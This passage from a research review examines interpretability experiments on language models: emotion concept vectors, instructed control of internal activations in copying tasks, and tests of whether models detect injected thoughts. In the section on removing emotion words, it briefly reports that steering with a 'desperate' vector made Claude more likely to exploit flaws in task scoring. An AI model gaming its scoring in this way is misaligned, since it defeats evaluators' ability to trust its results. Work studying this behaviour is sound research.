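- For 52.6% of the emotions, the token with the highest score was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the highest-scoring passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Some of this is general to extreme scores, since random directions peaked on such tokens even more often.
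- Emotions with similar vectors tended to score highly on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 across all pairs of emotions. When Hollowell subtracted each document's average scores, which removes differences between documents in topic, the correlation fell only to 0.895.

The second result is good evidence that the documents' topics do not produce the relations between the vectors. However, it comes from the 723 highest-scoring documents, and it does not show that each vector contains only its emotion. The first result is a reason not to treat the highest-scoring token as the place where the model represents the emotion, even after cleaning.

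### A gain measured only against chance

Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, adapted the method to compare how emotions change over the course of real and simulated witness testimony. They built vectors for 23 emotions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations on 2,875 stories, using the same 25 topics for every emotion. They used 250 neutral stories for the projection. These are closer in form to the emotional stories than neutral dialogues would be, so their main components are more likely to include confounds specific to fiction.

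To check the vectors, the researchers scored 40 held-out stories per emotion and ranked the 23 emotions for each story. The correct emotion had a mean rank of 3.9. Guessing would give 12, the average of the ranks from 1 to 23. The paper describes the result as an improvement from 12 after the projection, which could suggest that the projection produced the gain, but it gives no mean rank for vectors without the projection. The result shows that the whole procedure works much better than chance, but the contribution of the neutral stories is unknown.

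Measuring that contribution would require ranking the same held-out stories with raw and cleaned vectors. A further comparison, projecting out the same number of random directions, would show whether any benefit depended on the directions coming from neutral text.

### Removing emotion words from the text

Researchers use projection to repair a vector after building it. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, instead removes emotion words such as "furious" from the text, so that a probe for anger cannot rely on them. Such words also make interventions harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding a vector for "desperate" made Claude more likely to exploit flaws in how a task was scored, and Keeman asks whether that vector represents desperation or words related to "desperate".

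Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 192 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. There are four scenes for each combination of eight emotions and six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal and medical failure. A scene about rage cannot include "furious", any close synonym or a phrase such as "lost his temper". Each scene has a neutral partner with the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one 82-word rage scene, a father finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawals. In the 81-word neutral version, the fund has grown by 4% and the brother co-signed when the account was opened.

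Another 48 scenes convey milder emotion. The last 48 are vivid descriptions with no human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass. A probe that responds as strongly to these descriptions as to the emotional scenes is probably detecting vivid description.

Keeman tested the scenes with a small language model trained to classify emotions in Reddit comments. On average, it gave the emotional scenes a 0.439 probability of being emotional and their neutral partners 0.236. But it identified the correct emotion in only 5.2% of the emotional scenes, compared with 82.5% of a set of texts that contained emotion words. This was below the 14.3% expected from guessing among its seven categories, because it labelled scenes for most of the emotions as disgust.

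The fall from 82.5% to 5.2% probably overstates the effect of emotion words, because the texts with emotion words came from a separate crowdsourced collection and differ from Keeman's scenes in more than vocabulary. A cleaner test would add emotion words to the same scenes. The classifier's result is also weak evidence about larger models. Emotion words explain little of what probes could detect in Keeman's earlier study, *Whether, Not Which* (2026). Probes on six versions of Llama and Gemma perfectly separated 96 emotional scenes of this kind from their neutral partners. Accuracy at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was only 1–7% lower than on text with emotion words, and the loss was smaller in larger models.

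The earlier study also checked whether the models represented topic instead of emotion. Its scenes conveyed grief through bereavement, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. If the models represented topic, scenes of grief over a death should have resembled other scenes about death more than scenes of grief over a career. But 96 scenes were too few to tell. The differences in cosine similarity were between 0.001 and 0.005, and the tests could reliably detect only differences of 0.009 or more. This was a main reason for building the larger set.

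Keeman counts the stories of Sofroniew and colleagues among materials whose vocabulary reveals the emotion. Hollowell's check suggests that this criticism is too strong, since stories written with the original prompt did not use their own emotion word. They can still contain other words that reveal the emotion, and Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the stories may favour stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion.

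Keeman's scenes have a similar weakness. A sentiment tool based on word lists still scored the emotional and neutral versions differently because of words such as "death" and "wrong". The design prevents a probe from separating the two versions by emotion words, but the probe could still use words for the events that cause the emotion.

Keeman also recommends using the pairs to build vectors, as in the last row of the earlier table. Subtracting the neutral college-fund scene from the emotional one should remove most of what comes from the family, the phone and the bank papers. The discovery of the theft would remain, along with words such as "withdrawal". Averaging over all six kinds of situation would weaken the contribution of words specific to one. Keeman has released the scenes, but the paper contains no probes or vectors built from the full set.

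## Copying a neutral sentence while thinking of something else

Concept vectors can show whether a model changes its own activations on request. Lindsey's copying experiment tests this by telling Claude models to think about an unrelated word while writing out only a given sentence. A second version of the prompt tells the model not to think about the word.

For each trial, Lindsey drew one of 50 sentences and one of 50 words at random. He recorded the activations on the tokens of the copied sentence and computed their cosine similarity with the word's concept vector, from which he had subtracted the average for his baseline words. For comparison, he did the same with the vectors for 100 other words.

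In every model Lindsey tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity was above baseline with the "think" prompt and lower with the "don't think" prompt. In most models it stayed somewhat above baseline even with "don't think". The gap between the two conditions appeared in the second half of the layers, and the signal was much stronger on some tokens than on others. In the Claude 3 models the signal lasted to the final layer, just before the output, and Lindsey compares it to a motor impulse. In Opus 4.1 the signal had returned to baseline by that layer. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction.

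### Why the sentence is unrelated and fixed

The experiment gives the model a fixed sentence to copy because a model told to think about aquariums and left to write freely might well write about fish. The aquarium vector would then match the text, and the experiment would show only that the model can write on a given subject.

The sentence also has to be unrelated to the word. Copying a sentence about a goldfish would raise the aquarium signal under both prompts, so a high value would no longer be evidence that the instruction had worked. The sentence must be the same under both prompts so that its own contribution to the similarity, which could vary with topic, length or grammar, cancels in the comparison. Both prompts contain the word "aquariums", so the gap between them cannot come merely from the model having read it.

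A fixed sentence keeps the concept out of the text, but the model may still be preparing to write about the concept. Lindsey raises this problem about an earlier experiment on activation control, in which the prompt implied that the model should produce related words. He concedes that his own experiment has a similar weakness, and that forbidding the model to write anything else reduces it but does not remove it.

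### Naming a thought and repeating the text

In a related test, Lindsey injected a concept vector into the model's activations on the tokens of a sentence. He asked the model either to say which word it thought about when reading the sentence or to repeat the sentence. If the injection simply made the model misread the sentence, the model would fail to repeat it.

Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of a sentence and a concept. To score the model's answer to the first request, he gave it to Claude Sonnet 4 with a list of ten words, one of them the injected concept, and asked which word the answer was most related to. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The second request, to repeat the sentence, counted as correct only if the whole sentence appeared in the response. A pair counted as a success if the model got both requests right.

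Every model did well above chance at its best layer and injection strength, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1's best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The result depends on the prompt, since removing the words "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse. Lindsey therefore treats the result as proof that the ability exists and makes no claim about how general it is.

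The sentence's topic matters more here than in the copying experiment, because the question prompts the model to name a word that the sentence brings to mind. A sentence about stars in the night sky could produce "constellations" without any injection. If "constellations" happened to be the injected concept, the trial would count as half a success. More often, the topic would make the model less likely to name the injected word. For example, a sentence about the beach might lead it to say "ocean" when the injected word was "denim".

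### How neutral the sentences are

Lindsey calls his sentences "random" and describes the word as "unrelated" to them. He does not call them neutral or report measuring their neutrality. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B*, a 2026 replication, uses the same list and describes it as "50 neutral sentences".

Many of the sentences have a topic. "She collected seashells every summer at the beach" is about the seaside, and others are about Egyptian artefacts, Saturn's rings and airline safety demonstrations. Each is neutral only relative to a particular word. The seashell sentence is a reasonable carrier for "algorithms" but a poor one for "oceans", which is also on Lindsey's list of concepts.

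Lindsey paired sentences and words at random, so some of the 2,500 possible pairs are related. In four, the sentence contains the exact concept word ("lightning", "snow", "bread" and "memories"). In two more, it contains a close variant ("tree" for "trees" and "snowflakes" for "snow"). Looser matches are more common, such as a sentence about an orchestra tuning up and the word "trumpets". But even if 50 pairs were closely related, a random draw of 50 would include only one on average, which is too few to explain results well above chance.

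*Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* tested all 2,500 combinations of sentence and concept under each instruction. Under "don't think", the model changed the sentence only four times, and each time the sentence involved the forbidden concept. Told not to think about bread, it turned "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" into "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". Told not to think about plastic, it changed "bubble wrap" to "cushioning air pockets". The original sentence never uses the word "plastic", so excluding sentences that contain the concept word would have missed this case.

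### Prompts that only mention the word

The "think" and "don't think" prompts differ in tone as well as in instruction, so any positive phrase containing "aquariums" might raise the signal and any negative one might lower it. To check this, Lindsey kept the copying task but replaced the instruction with a remark, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". Another pair of prompts asserted or denied that aquariums exist.

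The prompt "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" worked about as well as a direct instruction. The closest control changes only who does the thinking. It says "If I think about aquariums", so the reward depends on the user's thoughts. In Opus 4.1, all these control prompts produced a much smaller gap between their positive and negative versions than the real instructions did, or no gap at all.

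Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism that fits these results. Attention, which transformers use to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, may carry some trace of the word to everything that follows. That would explain why the signal often stays above baseline under "don't think". An instruction to think about the word might then mark it as worth more attention. He suspects that models acquired this mechanism for when a user asks them to talk about a topic, and that they reuse it in the copying task.

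### Replications in open models

A replication published in July 2026 tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. It used Lindsey's words and sentences. The researchers supplied the copied sentence instead of letting the model generate it, so the tokens were identical under every prompt.

They made two changes to the measurement, the first of which was to the baseline. By their reading, Lindsey compared his layer-by-layer averages with a cosine similarity of zero. But activations share a large common part, which can overlap with a concept vector whatever the model is doing, so a value above zero doesn't necessarily mean the concept is present. They instead measured the activations' similarity to vectors for unrelated concepts and used the 95% interval of those values as the baseline.

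The second change applied to Gemma 3, in which a few entries of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Suppose the common part of an activation is (100, 0), the instruction to think about bread adds (0, 5), and the bread vector points along (0, 1). The cosine similarity is then only about 0.05, even though (0, 5) points in the same direction as the bread vector. The researchers ran 50 prompts that asked only for a plain copy, averaged the activations on the copied tokens, and subtracted that average from Gemma's activations, which in the example removes the (100, 0). Because the 50 prompts named no concept, the correction could not add or remove information about the concept being tested.

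With these baselines, every model showed the concept above baseline under "think" and close to baseline under "don't think". The gap was again much smaller for prompts that only mentioned the word. It showed no clear trend with model size, although each family had few models. The researchers argue that an ability already present in a model with 0.3 billion parameters is unlikely to involve the model monitoring its own thoughts, and that Lindsey's attention mechanism is a better explanation. Their evidence for this is indirect because they did not examine the attention circuits.

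*Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* let the model write the sentence itself, which showed how often the instruction changes the text. Of 2,500 copies made under "think", 712 were not exact, usually because the model had worked the concept into the sentence. The author excluded the pairs containing these copies and expects that this weakened the measured effect, since the concept was probably most active in them. But if the instruction changes the text this often, some of the signal in the exact copies may come from the model nearly writing the concept word, which the experiment does not test.

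This replication added a third condition, in which the model was told to write the sentence and the prompt never mentioned the concept. Compared with this condition, similarity rose less than a tenth as much under "don't think" as under "think". Even the rise under "think" was small, well within the spread of similarities for unrelated words, whereas Lindsey's values for Claude were outside it.

The choice of instrument explains part of this weakness. In Gemma, vectors taken from the end of the "Tell me about" prompt, as in Lindsey's method, barely distinguished text about a concept from unrelated text, so the figures use vectors read on the concept word itself in four short sentences. A more elaborate tool, a natural language autoencoder, described activations in words, and a second language model scored how clearly each description referred to the concept on a scale from 0 to 100. The average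 score across 8 concepts and 16 sentences was 54.4 under "think", 1.2 under "don't think" and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned the concept.

### A benchmark of 25 models

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned the copying task into a benchmark. They tested 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters on 50 sentences and ten of Lindsey's concepts. They describe the sentences as "topically neutral", based on a selection rule rather than a measurement of neutrality: they wrote 49 of them to avoid the ten concept words. The remaining sentence, kept from Lindsey's list for comparison, is about an old photograph, which is related to one of the ten concepts, "cameras".

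Their baseline is the same request to copy with no instruction about thinking. For each sentence, they measured how far the activations extended along the concept vector, averaged over the copied tokens. They then computed

d′ = (mean with instruction − mean without) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the no-instruction values across the 50 sentences. A d′ of 6 means that the instruction raised the concept by six times its ordinary variation from sentence to sentence.

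The units of d′ therefore depend on the choice of sentences. If the sentences were more alike, s would probably be smaller and every d′ larger, even with the same models. This also helps to reconcile two results for Gemma 3 27B. Kowalski and colleagues compared the effect with how much one concept varies between sentences, and found a d′ of 6.08. The earlier replication compared the effect with how much different concepts vary on the same sentence, and found that it fell within the spread for unrelated words. The two studies also used different vectors and layers.

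The benchmark combines six measures:

- how far "think" raises the concept above the no-instruction level
- how far "don't think" pushes it below that level
- whether requests to think at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 produce increasing values
- whether the concept appears in the requested part of the sentence
- the d′ for "think" on the type of word where it is weakest
- whether the effect concentrates in a requested layer

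Each measure becomes a number p, where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. The overall score is

S = 2(p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆)^(1/6) − 1

Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. The table shows five of the models, with the share of each model's copies that Kowalski and colleagues accepted as correct.

| Model | d′ for "think" | d′ on weakest word type | Score S | Copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
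| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 3.42 | 0.538 | 88.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.81 | 2.94 | 0.415 | 68.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 1.78 | 0.351 | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 0.16 | 0.249 | 100.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | −0.20 | 0.059 | 99.8% |

A score of 0.538 is higher than it looks, because no model could target a layer and most could only bring a concept back to the no-instruction level, not below it. A model with no control on those two measures and full control on the other four would score only 0.59. For three of those four, Kowalski and colleagues set full control slightly above the best result in their set of models, so the scores are partly relative to that set.

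Larger models did not score higher, and in five of the seven families the newest model scored lowest. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the post that introduced the benchmark, suggests that newer models may do their "thinking" somewhere that this method does not measure. Alternatively, newer models may be less likely to let the extra word interfere with copying. The five lowest-scoring models all had at least 99.6% of their copies accepted, but the pattern is not consistent, since Qwen 3.5 9B scored 0.456 with 99.9% accepted.

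The test for a correct copy was also lenient, requiring a similarity of at least 0.85 to the target on a measure based on shared runs of characters. One of the 50 sentences begins "The bus was crowded", and adding "bread" before "bus" would still give a similarity of about 0.95. Some accepted copies could therefore contain the concept word, which the fixed sentence is supposed to prevent. Requiring exact copies, or supplying the sentence as in the July replication, would avoid this.

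### Where in the sentence the concept appears

Kowalski and colleagues also tagged every token in the sentences by part of speech and computed d′ separately for nine categories. Averaged over 20 models, the effect of "think" was strongest on punctuation and determiners such as "the", and weaker on nouns and other content words. Under "don't think", any remaining trace of the concept was strongest in the same categories. In most models, even the weakest category showed a reasonable effect, so the concept was present throughout the sentence.

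Their explanation is that a noun's activation has to carry a lot of information for the copy to succeed, while a comma's has room for something else. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* reports a similar pattern but attributes it to what the model might write next. In "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", the signal for "blood" was strong on "the", which "blood" could follow, and weaker on "sunset", which it could not.

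Determiners fit both the spare-capacity and next-word explanations. Punctuation does too, because a noun can follow a comma. In the July replication, models under "think" also often predicted a comma or something similar where the sentence should have ended, as if the sentence were going to continue. The next-word explanation also fits the 712 altered copies better. A carrier sentence with few places where the concept could grammatically come next would help to distinguish the two explanations.

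When Kowalski and colleagues told the models to think about the concept only on punctuation or only on adjectives, the signal did not concentrate on those tokens. Instructions to think about it in a particular region of the sentence worked better, especially when that region was the end.

### A thought or a record of the instruction

A reader of *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* objected in the comments that the signal might represent the task instead of a thought about the concept. A model told to think about bread has to keep track that bread matters to the user's request. It could store something like "extra topic: bread, strength: 4" and use this record while copying. The bread vector would detect the record, and a request to think about bread more intensely or during a particular part of the sentence would change it.

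The objection also affects the "don't think" result. To follow that instruction, the model may need to represent that bread is to be avoided, and it could do so along a different direction from its ordinary representation of bread. A return to baseline along the bread vector would then show only that the concept is absent in its usual form.

The researchers replied that this was possible, but that such a record seemed to fit the spirit of what they wanted to measure. A model might have operations for thinking about bread and for thinking hard about it, but none for setting an exact strength, and finer-grained tasks could reveal the difference. The reader answered that it was then a stretch to say the benchmark measured control over activations, since different prompts might just produce different representations of the task. The researchers said they did not quite see the distinction, because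 they count it as control if activations change in the requested way when the model receives the request.

The results support the practical claim that an instruction can change what a concept vector detects in otherwise identical text. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) examines whether models can control their activations. The copying task does not provide the evidence needed for the stronger claim that the model is thinking about bread in a sense that goes beyond following the request. A more neutral sentence would not help, because the model would copy the same sentence whether it was thinking about bread in that sense or only following the request.

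In another experiment by Kowalski and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials while instructed to think about one of 30 concepts. The researchers subtracted the average rise along the other 29 concept vectors from the rise along the named concept's vector. The difference was positive, though on the hardest problems its uncertainty range included zero. A general state of "the user wants me to think about something" would have raised all 30 concepts about equally, so at least part of the signal is specific to the named concept. That part could still be a record of the instruction, which has to include the word.

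Prompts that only mention the word come closer to testing the objection, but they do not make the word part of the model's task. A prompt could do that by asking the model to copy the sentence and saying that a question about bread will follow, without telling it to think about bread. If the signal rose as much as it does under "think about bread", relevance to the task would be enough to explain the rise.

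## Finding which of several neutral sentences was altered

The prompt names the concept in the copying task, but in an injection experiment it doesn't indicate what the researcher added or where. When researchers asked smaller models Lindsey's direct question about whether they noticed an injection, the answers were hard to interpret, so the researchers instead began asking which of several neutral sentences had received the injection.

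### The trouble with asking yes or no

Hahami and colleagues measured the general push towards "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The pushes on the detection question and on unrelated factual questions correlated at r = 0.999, and their average difference was −0.01 ± 0.03 points, so there was no sign of detection.

The apparent accuracy of 97.3% also depended on correcting for the model's preference for "no", which was 3.96 points without an injection. At the best setting, injection shifted the model 3.19 points towards "yes", so without the correction it would still have answered "no" on average.

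In *Introspection or confusion?*, the physicist Victor Godet describes the same problem. He injected into a model a vector made from a greeting in ordinary type and the same greeting in capitals. The model sometimes answered "yes" when he asked about an injected thought, but it also sometimes agreed that 1 + 1 = 3. Random vectors had a similar effect on its answers about injected thoughts.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on 14 open models, suggests that injection weakens strong preferences in either direction, rather than only biasing models towards "yes". It tended to move models towards "yes" on questions like "Is the Earth flat?", but often moved them towards "no" on questions like "Is the Earth round?". Control questions whose right answer is always "no" reveal only the shift towards "yes".

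Averaged over the 14 models, the push on the detection question exceeded the push on factual questions by 0.013 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But individual models differed widely: the excess was 4.14 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The average therefore does not show that every model lacks the ability.

### Asking where the injection is

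Godet (2025), in *Introspection via localization*, proposed a task that a push towards "yes" cannot affect:

1. Draw five sentences from a pool of 100, such as "The child plays in the park", and one vector from a set of 50. Each vector is a difference between activations for two contrasting texts.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, list the five numbered sentences, and ask where the injected thought is.
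3. Write the start of the model's answer, which says that it detects an injected thought and ends with the word "SENTENCE". The model only has to supply the number.
4. Inject the vector into every token of sentence 1 and record the number the model gives. Repeat for the other four sentences, changing nothing else.

Godet tested many open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, injecting a quarter of the way through each network. The ability appeared at around one billion parameters and improved with size. When he tried every layer of Gemma 3 27B, accuracy reached 98% at layer 18 of 62. That figure comes from only 50 predictions and is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of many layers, but guessing would be right only 20% of the time.

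Hahami and colleagues use almost the same prompt with ten sentences. They tested 10 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B at 11 layers and 7 strengths, with 500 predictions for each combination. Accuracy reached 88% at layer 2, 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4, compared with 10% for guessing. From layer 11 onwards, it was at chance or below.

They attribute the fall to late injections leaving too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and to the network damping the disturbance as it passes through later layers. The way they measure strength may also contribute. Their strength α is the absolute length of the added vector, and activations in transformers usually grow longer with depth, so the same α is a relatively weaker disturbance in a later layer. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they tested strengths up to 20.

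In a second task, they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. At layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths of 2 and 6, against 50% for guessing. The answers therefore depend on the size of the disturbance as well as its location.

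Godet suggests that small models do well at localisation but poorly at Lindsey's task because localisation only requires a model to notice the injection, while Lindsey's task also requires it to be willing to report what it noticed.

### Why cycling the injection works

Suppose the list has k sentences and the researcher runs the model k times, with the injection in a different sentence each time. If the text alone determines the answer, the model gives the same answer in every run. That answer is correct in exactly one run, so the model's accuracy is 1/k.

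The result also holds when the answers are partly random. Let pⱼ be the probability that the model names sentence j, and suppose this does not depend on where the injection is. The expected score is then

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k = 1/k

because the probabilities add up to one. The derivation makes no assumption about the sentences. A model that always names the first sentence, the longest sentence or the one about a dog scores 1/k. The concept behind the vector doesn't help either, because all k runs use the same vector. If injecting "dogs" anywhere in the list drew the model to "The dog barks loudly", it would still be right only once in k runs.

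A reader who repeated Godet's experiment included a condition in which nothing was changed. Both models had an accuracy of 20.0%, as the derivation predicts for five sentences.

A score above 1/k therefore shows that the answer depends on the position of the injection, whether or not the sentences are neutral. Neutral sentences are still useful, because a conspicuous sentence can hide the ability. Suppose the model names such a sentence in a share q of runs regardless of the injection, and otherwise finds the injection with accuracy a. Its score is

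q/k + (1 − q)a

With five sentences, a = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the score falls from 90% to 55%.

The rotation excludes only explanations in which the injection's position makes no difference. An injection might still make its sentence read strangely, or make the model name that sentence in answer to any question. The rotation therefore doesn't justify Godet's stronger conclusion that there is "no way to fake high accuracy on this task" and that success must mean the model has introspective abilities.

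### Asking a different question about the same injection

If an injection made the model name the sentence it altered in answer to any question, the score would not depend on the question. A reader of Godet's post tested this on Qwen2.5-14B with 500 predictions per question, where guessing would again score 20%. Like the other results from the replies, these are informal and have not been peer reviewed.

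| Question about the five sentences | Answers naming the injected sentence |
|---|---|
| Which contains the injected thought? | 89.2% |
| Which is most abstract? | 90.0% |
| Which stands out? | 80.4% |
| Which do you prefer? | 4.6% |
| Which is most concrete? | 1.0% |

The injection does not make the model name the injected sentence in answer to every question. When asked for the most concrete sentence, the model almost never chose the injected one. In another reader's test, where the prompt asked for a sentence but did not mention injected thoughts, Qwen2.5-14B chose the injected one in 28.2% of runs and Gemma 3 27B in 12.0%.

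However, the model found the injected sentence just as often when asked for the most abstract one as when asked about an injected thought. The reader who ran the test suggested that the vectors may encode abstractness, because they come from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", or "fire" and "light". Adding one to "The dog barks loudly" could make the model process the sentence as if it were about something more general. The model could then answer either question just by comparing what the five sentences seem to mean.

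Godet took the same result as support for his view, since an injected thought might well seem abstract or out of place to the model. Both interpretations fit the table. Reversing the vectors, so that they point from "animal" to "dog", would help show whether the model is sensitive to abstractness in particular or to something more general. If abstractness is the cue, accuracy on the injected-thought question should drop with the reversed vectors.

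The two results for the preference question conflict. Godet reported chance accuracy when he asked "Which sentence do you prefer?", while the reader's 4.6% is far below chance. Chance accuracy would mean the injection had no effect on the choice, whereas 4.6% means the model avoided the injected sentence. The two may have used different models or injection strengths, but Godet gives neither in his reply. Both results count against the idea that the injection attracts the model's answer whatever the question, but they support different conclusions about whether it changes how the model evaluates the sentence.

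### Changing the text instead of the activations

Another reader altered the text of one sentence, without injecting a vector, and asked each model where the injected thought was. The first two columns show how often each model named the altered sentence. For the last two columns, the reader altered one sentence and injected a vector into another, apparently on the Qwen model.

| Alteration | Named, Qwen2.5-14B | Named, Gemma 3 27B | With both: injected sentence named | With both: altered sentence named |
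|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 100.0% | 100.0% | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Gibberish | 99.6% | 98.2% | 6.6% | 89.1% |
| One word per line | 94.4% | 98.8% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| All capitals | 92.2% | 84.6% | 27.6% | 71.3% |
| French | 87.2% | 87.0% | 60.1% | 36.6% |

With an injection and no altered text, the models named the injected sentence in 90.2% and 89.8% of runs. A few typos made the models report an injected thought more reliably than an actual injection did.

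The runs without an injection are weaker evidence than they look, because the prepared answer already states that there is an injected thought. The model can't answer that there is none, and no sentence number is correct, so naming the strangest sentence is a reasonable guess. The runs with both an injection and typos are more informative, because a correct answer existed and typos still drew 93.8% of the model's answers away from the injected sentence.

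The reader also tried warning the model that one sentence might be a decoy that looks unusual but contains no injected thought. This hardly helped with typos, where the share of correct answers rose from 6.1% to 7.3%. The share rose from 6.6% to 21.4% with gibberish and fell from 60.1% to 54.2% with French. The model mostly failed to use the warning, even though the typos were in the text it was given.

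### The odd one out in a uniform list

Nearly all the sentences in these pools are short, present-tense statements about a person, an animal or the weather. This similarity reduces the chance that the model will favour one sentence, but it also means the model can solve the task simply by naming the sentence that differs most from the others.

Suppose each of five sentences has a score for how unusual its activations are compared with the rest of the list, and the model names the sentence with the highest score. In a neutral list, the scores might be 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2. An injection that adds 5 to any one score makes it the highest, so the model gets all five runs right if each run injects into a different sentence. If the fourth sentence contains typos and scores 20, it has the highest score wherever the injection is made. The model names the fourth sentence every time and gets one run in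 five right.

The rule needs information about activations, so it does not expose a flaw in the 1/k argument. However, it does not need information about what caused the difference in activations. A sentence in French and a sentence with an injected vector both have unusual activations for their place in the list, and the rule does not distinguish between them.

A better test of sensitivity to injections would make every sentence odd in a different way, such as typos in one, capitals in another and French in a third, and rotate the injection through them. The 1/k argument would still hold. A model that looked only for the largest difference would tend to name the sentence that was already strangest, while a model that could recognise an injection would still find it. The runs with both an injection and an alteration are a first step towards this test, and Qwen2.5-14B mostly did badly on them.

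### Noise in one of two identical sentences

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, removed two complications of these experiments, the differences between sentences and the meaning of the vector. They gave the model two copies of the same sentence, disturbed the activations of one copy, and asked it which copy they had disturbed. They used either dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero and rescales the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers from a normal distribution. Neither corresponds to a concept such as abstractness.

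All eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, reached an accuracy of around 80% or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. The sentences came from Wikipedia articles, and two pools of synthetic sentences gave much the same results. The sentence does not have to be neutral when the two copies are identical, because its topic and style are the same in both.

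The researchers also tested whether models simply name the disturbed sentence whatever the question. They used two sentences on different topics, such as animals and cities, disturbed one, and asked which was about animals. A model that always named the disturbed sentence would be right half the time. At strengths where the models could locate the disturbance, they answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. This rules out a strong bias towards naming the disturbed sentence. A weaker bias could go unnoticed because the topic questions have obvious answers. A question without an obvious answer, such as which sentence the model prefers, would be a stricter test.

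The disturbance may also have made the sentence less probable to the model. To check this, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to the second copy with and without the disturbance. In most models the disturbed copy was more probable, so choosing the less probable sentence would have given the wrong answer. The researchers speculate that models track how far activations lie from the usual range for that layer and token. If so, the models would be applying a version of the odd-one-out rule to activations instead of words.

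Results were less consistent when models saw only one sentence and were asked whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most models said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise, and the disturbances did not comparably increase "yes" answers to questions with obvious answers. But Olmo 3.1 32B rarely reported a disturbance that it could locate almost perfectly in a pair. An analysis of its training stages found that training on preferred answers had made it more likely to say "no" whenever a question had no clear answer. This fits Godet's suggestion that some models detect more than they report.

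### Whether success counts as introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on something in the model's internal state that an observer could not work out from the input. The second is that the model must represent something about its own representations, for example that its normal processing has changed.

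Injection experiments meet the first condition by design. For localisation, the 1/k argument makes this precise, since the text is the same in all k runs and cannot reveal which sentence was altered. Singh and colleagues argue that it remains open whether the experiments meet the second condition. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length would detect many injections correctly without needing to represent its activations as its own.

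Their experiment tested detection, using Lindsey's question, rather than localisation. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had seemed to detect injections reliably, with few false alarms on ordinary prompts, but both often reported an injected thought in this condition too.

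A model that has just learned of its obsession might reasonably call it an injected thought if the only alternative is to report nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the answer for an internal intervention, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They do not rule out introspection, and accept that a model could monitor its own state without identifying what had disturbed it.

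Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, agree that models detect an anomaly without identifying its content, but they count this as introspection. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%, and neither did so in any of the 80 runs without an injection. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses about the concept. If Qwen had partial information about the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

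The mismatch test in *Introspection or entropy?* supports the same conclusion. When models were asked about a thought of "oceans", injecting "masquerades" moved them towards "yes" about as much as injecting "oceans" did. The difference was not significant in any of the 14 models.

Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. On their reading, people can notice that something unusual has happened in their thinking and then make up an explanation of what it was. On this view, a general anomaly detector is a mechanism of introspection, while Singh and colleagues treat it as a simpler explanation that researchers must rule out before concluding that a model introspects. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as introspection.

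Whether an oddity in the text is enough to trigger a report remains an open question. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." early in the prompt with an out-of-place concept word, such as "Bread." Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one. The typo results don't necessarily contradict this, because the localisation prompt forces the model to name a sentence, while Lederman and Mahowald's models could answer that they had detected nothing. The obsession prompts did trigger false reports when models could answer no, but in different models and with a much stronger manipulation than one misplaced word.

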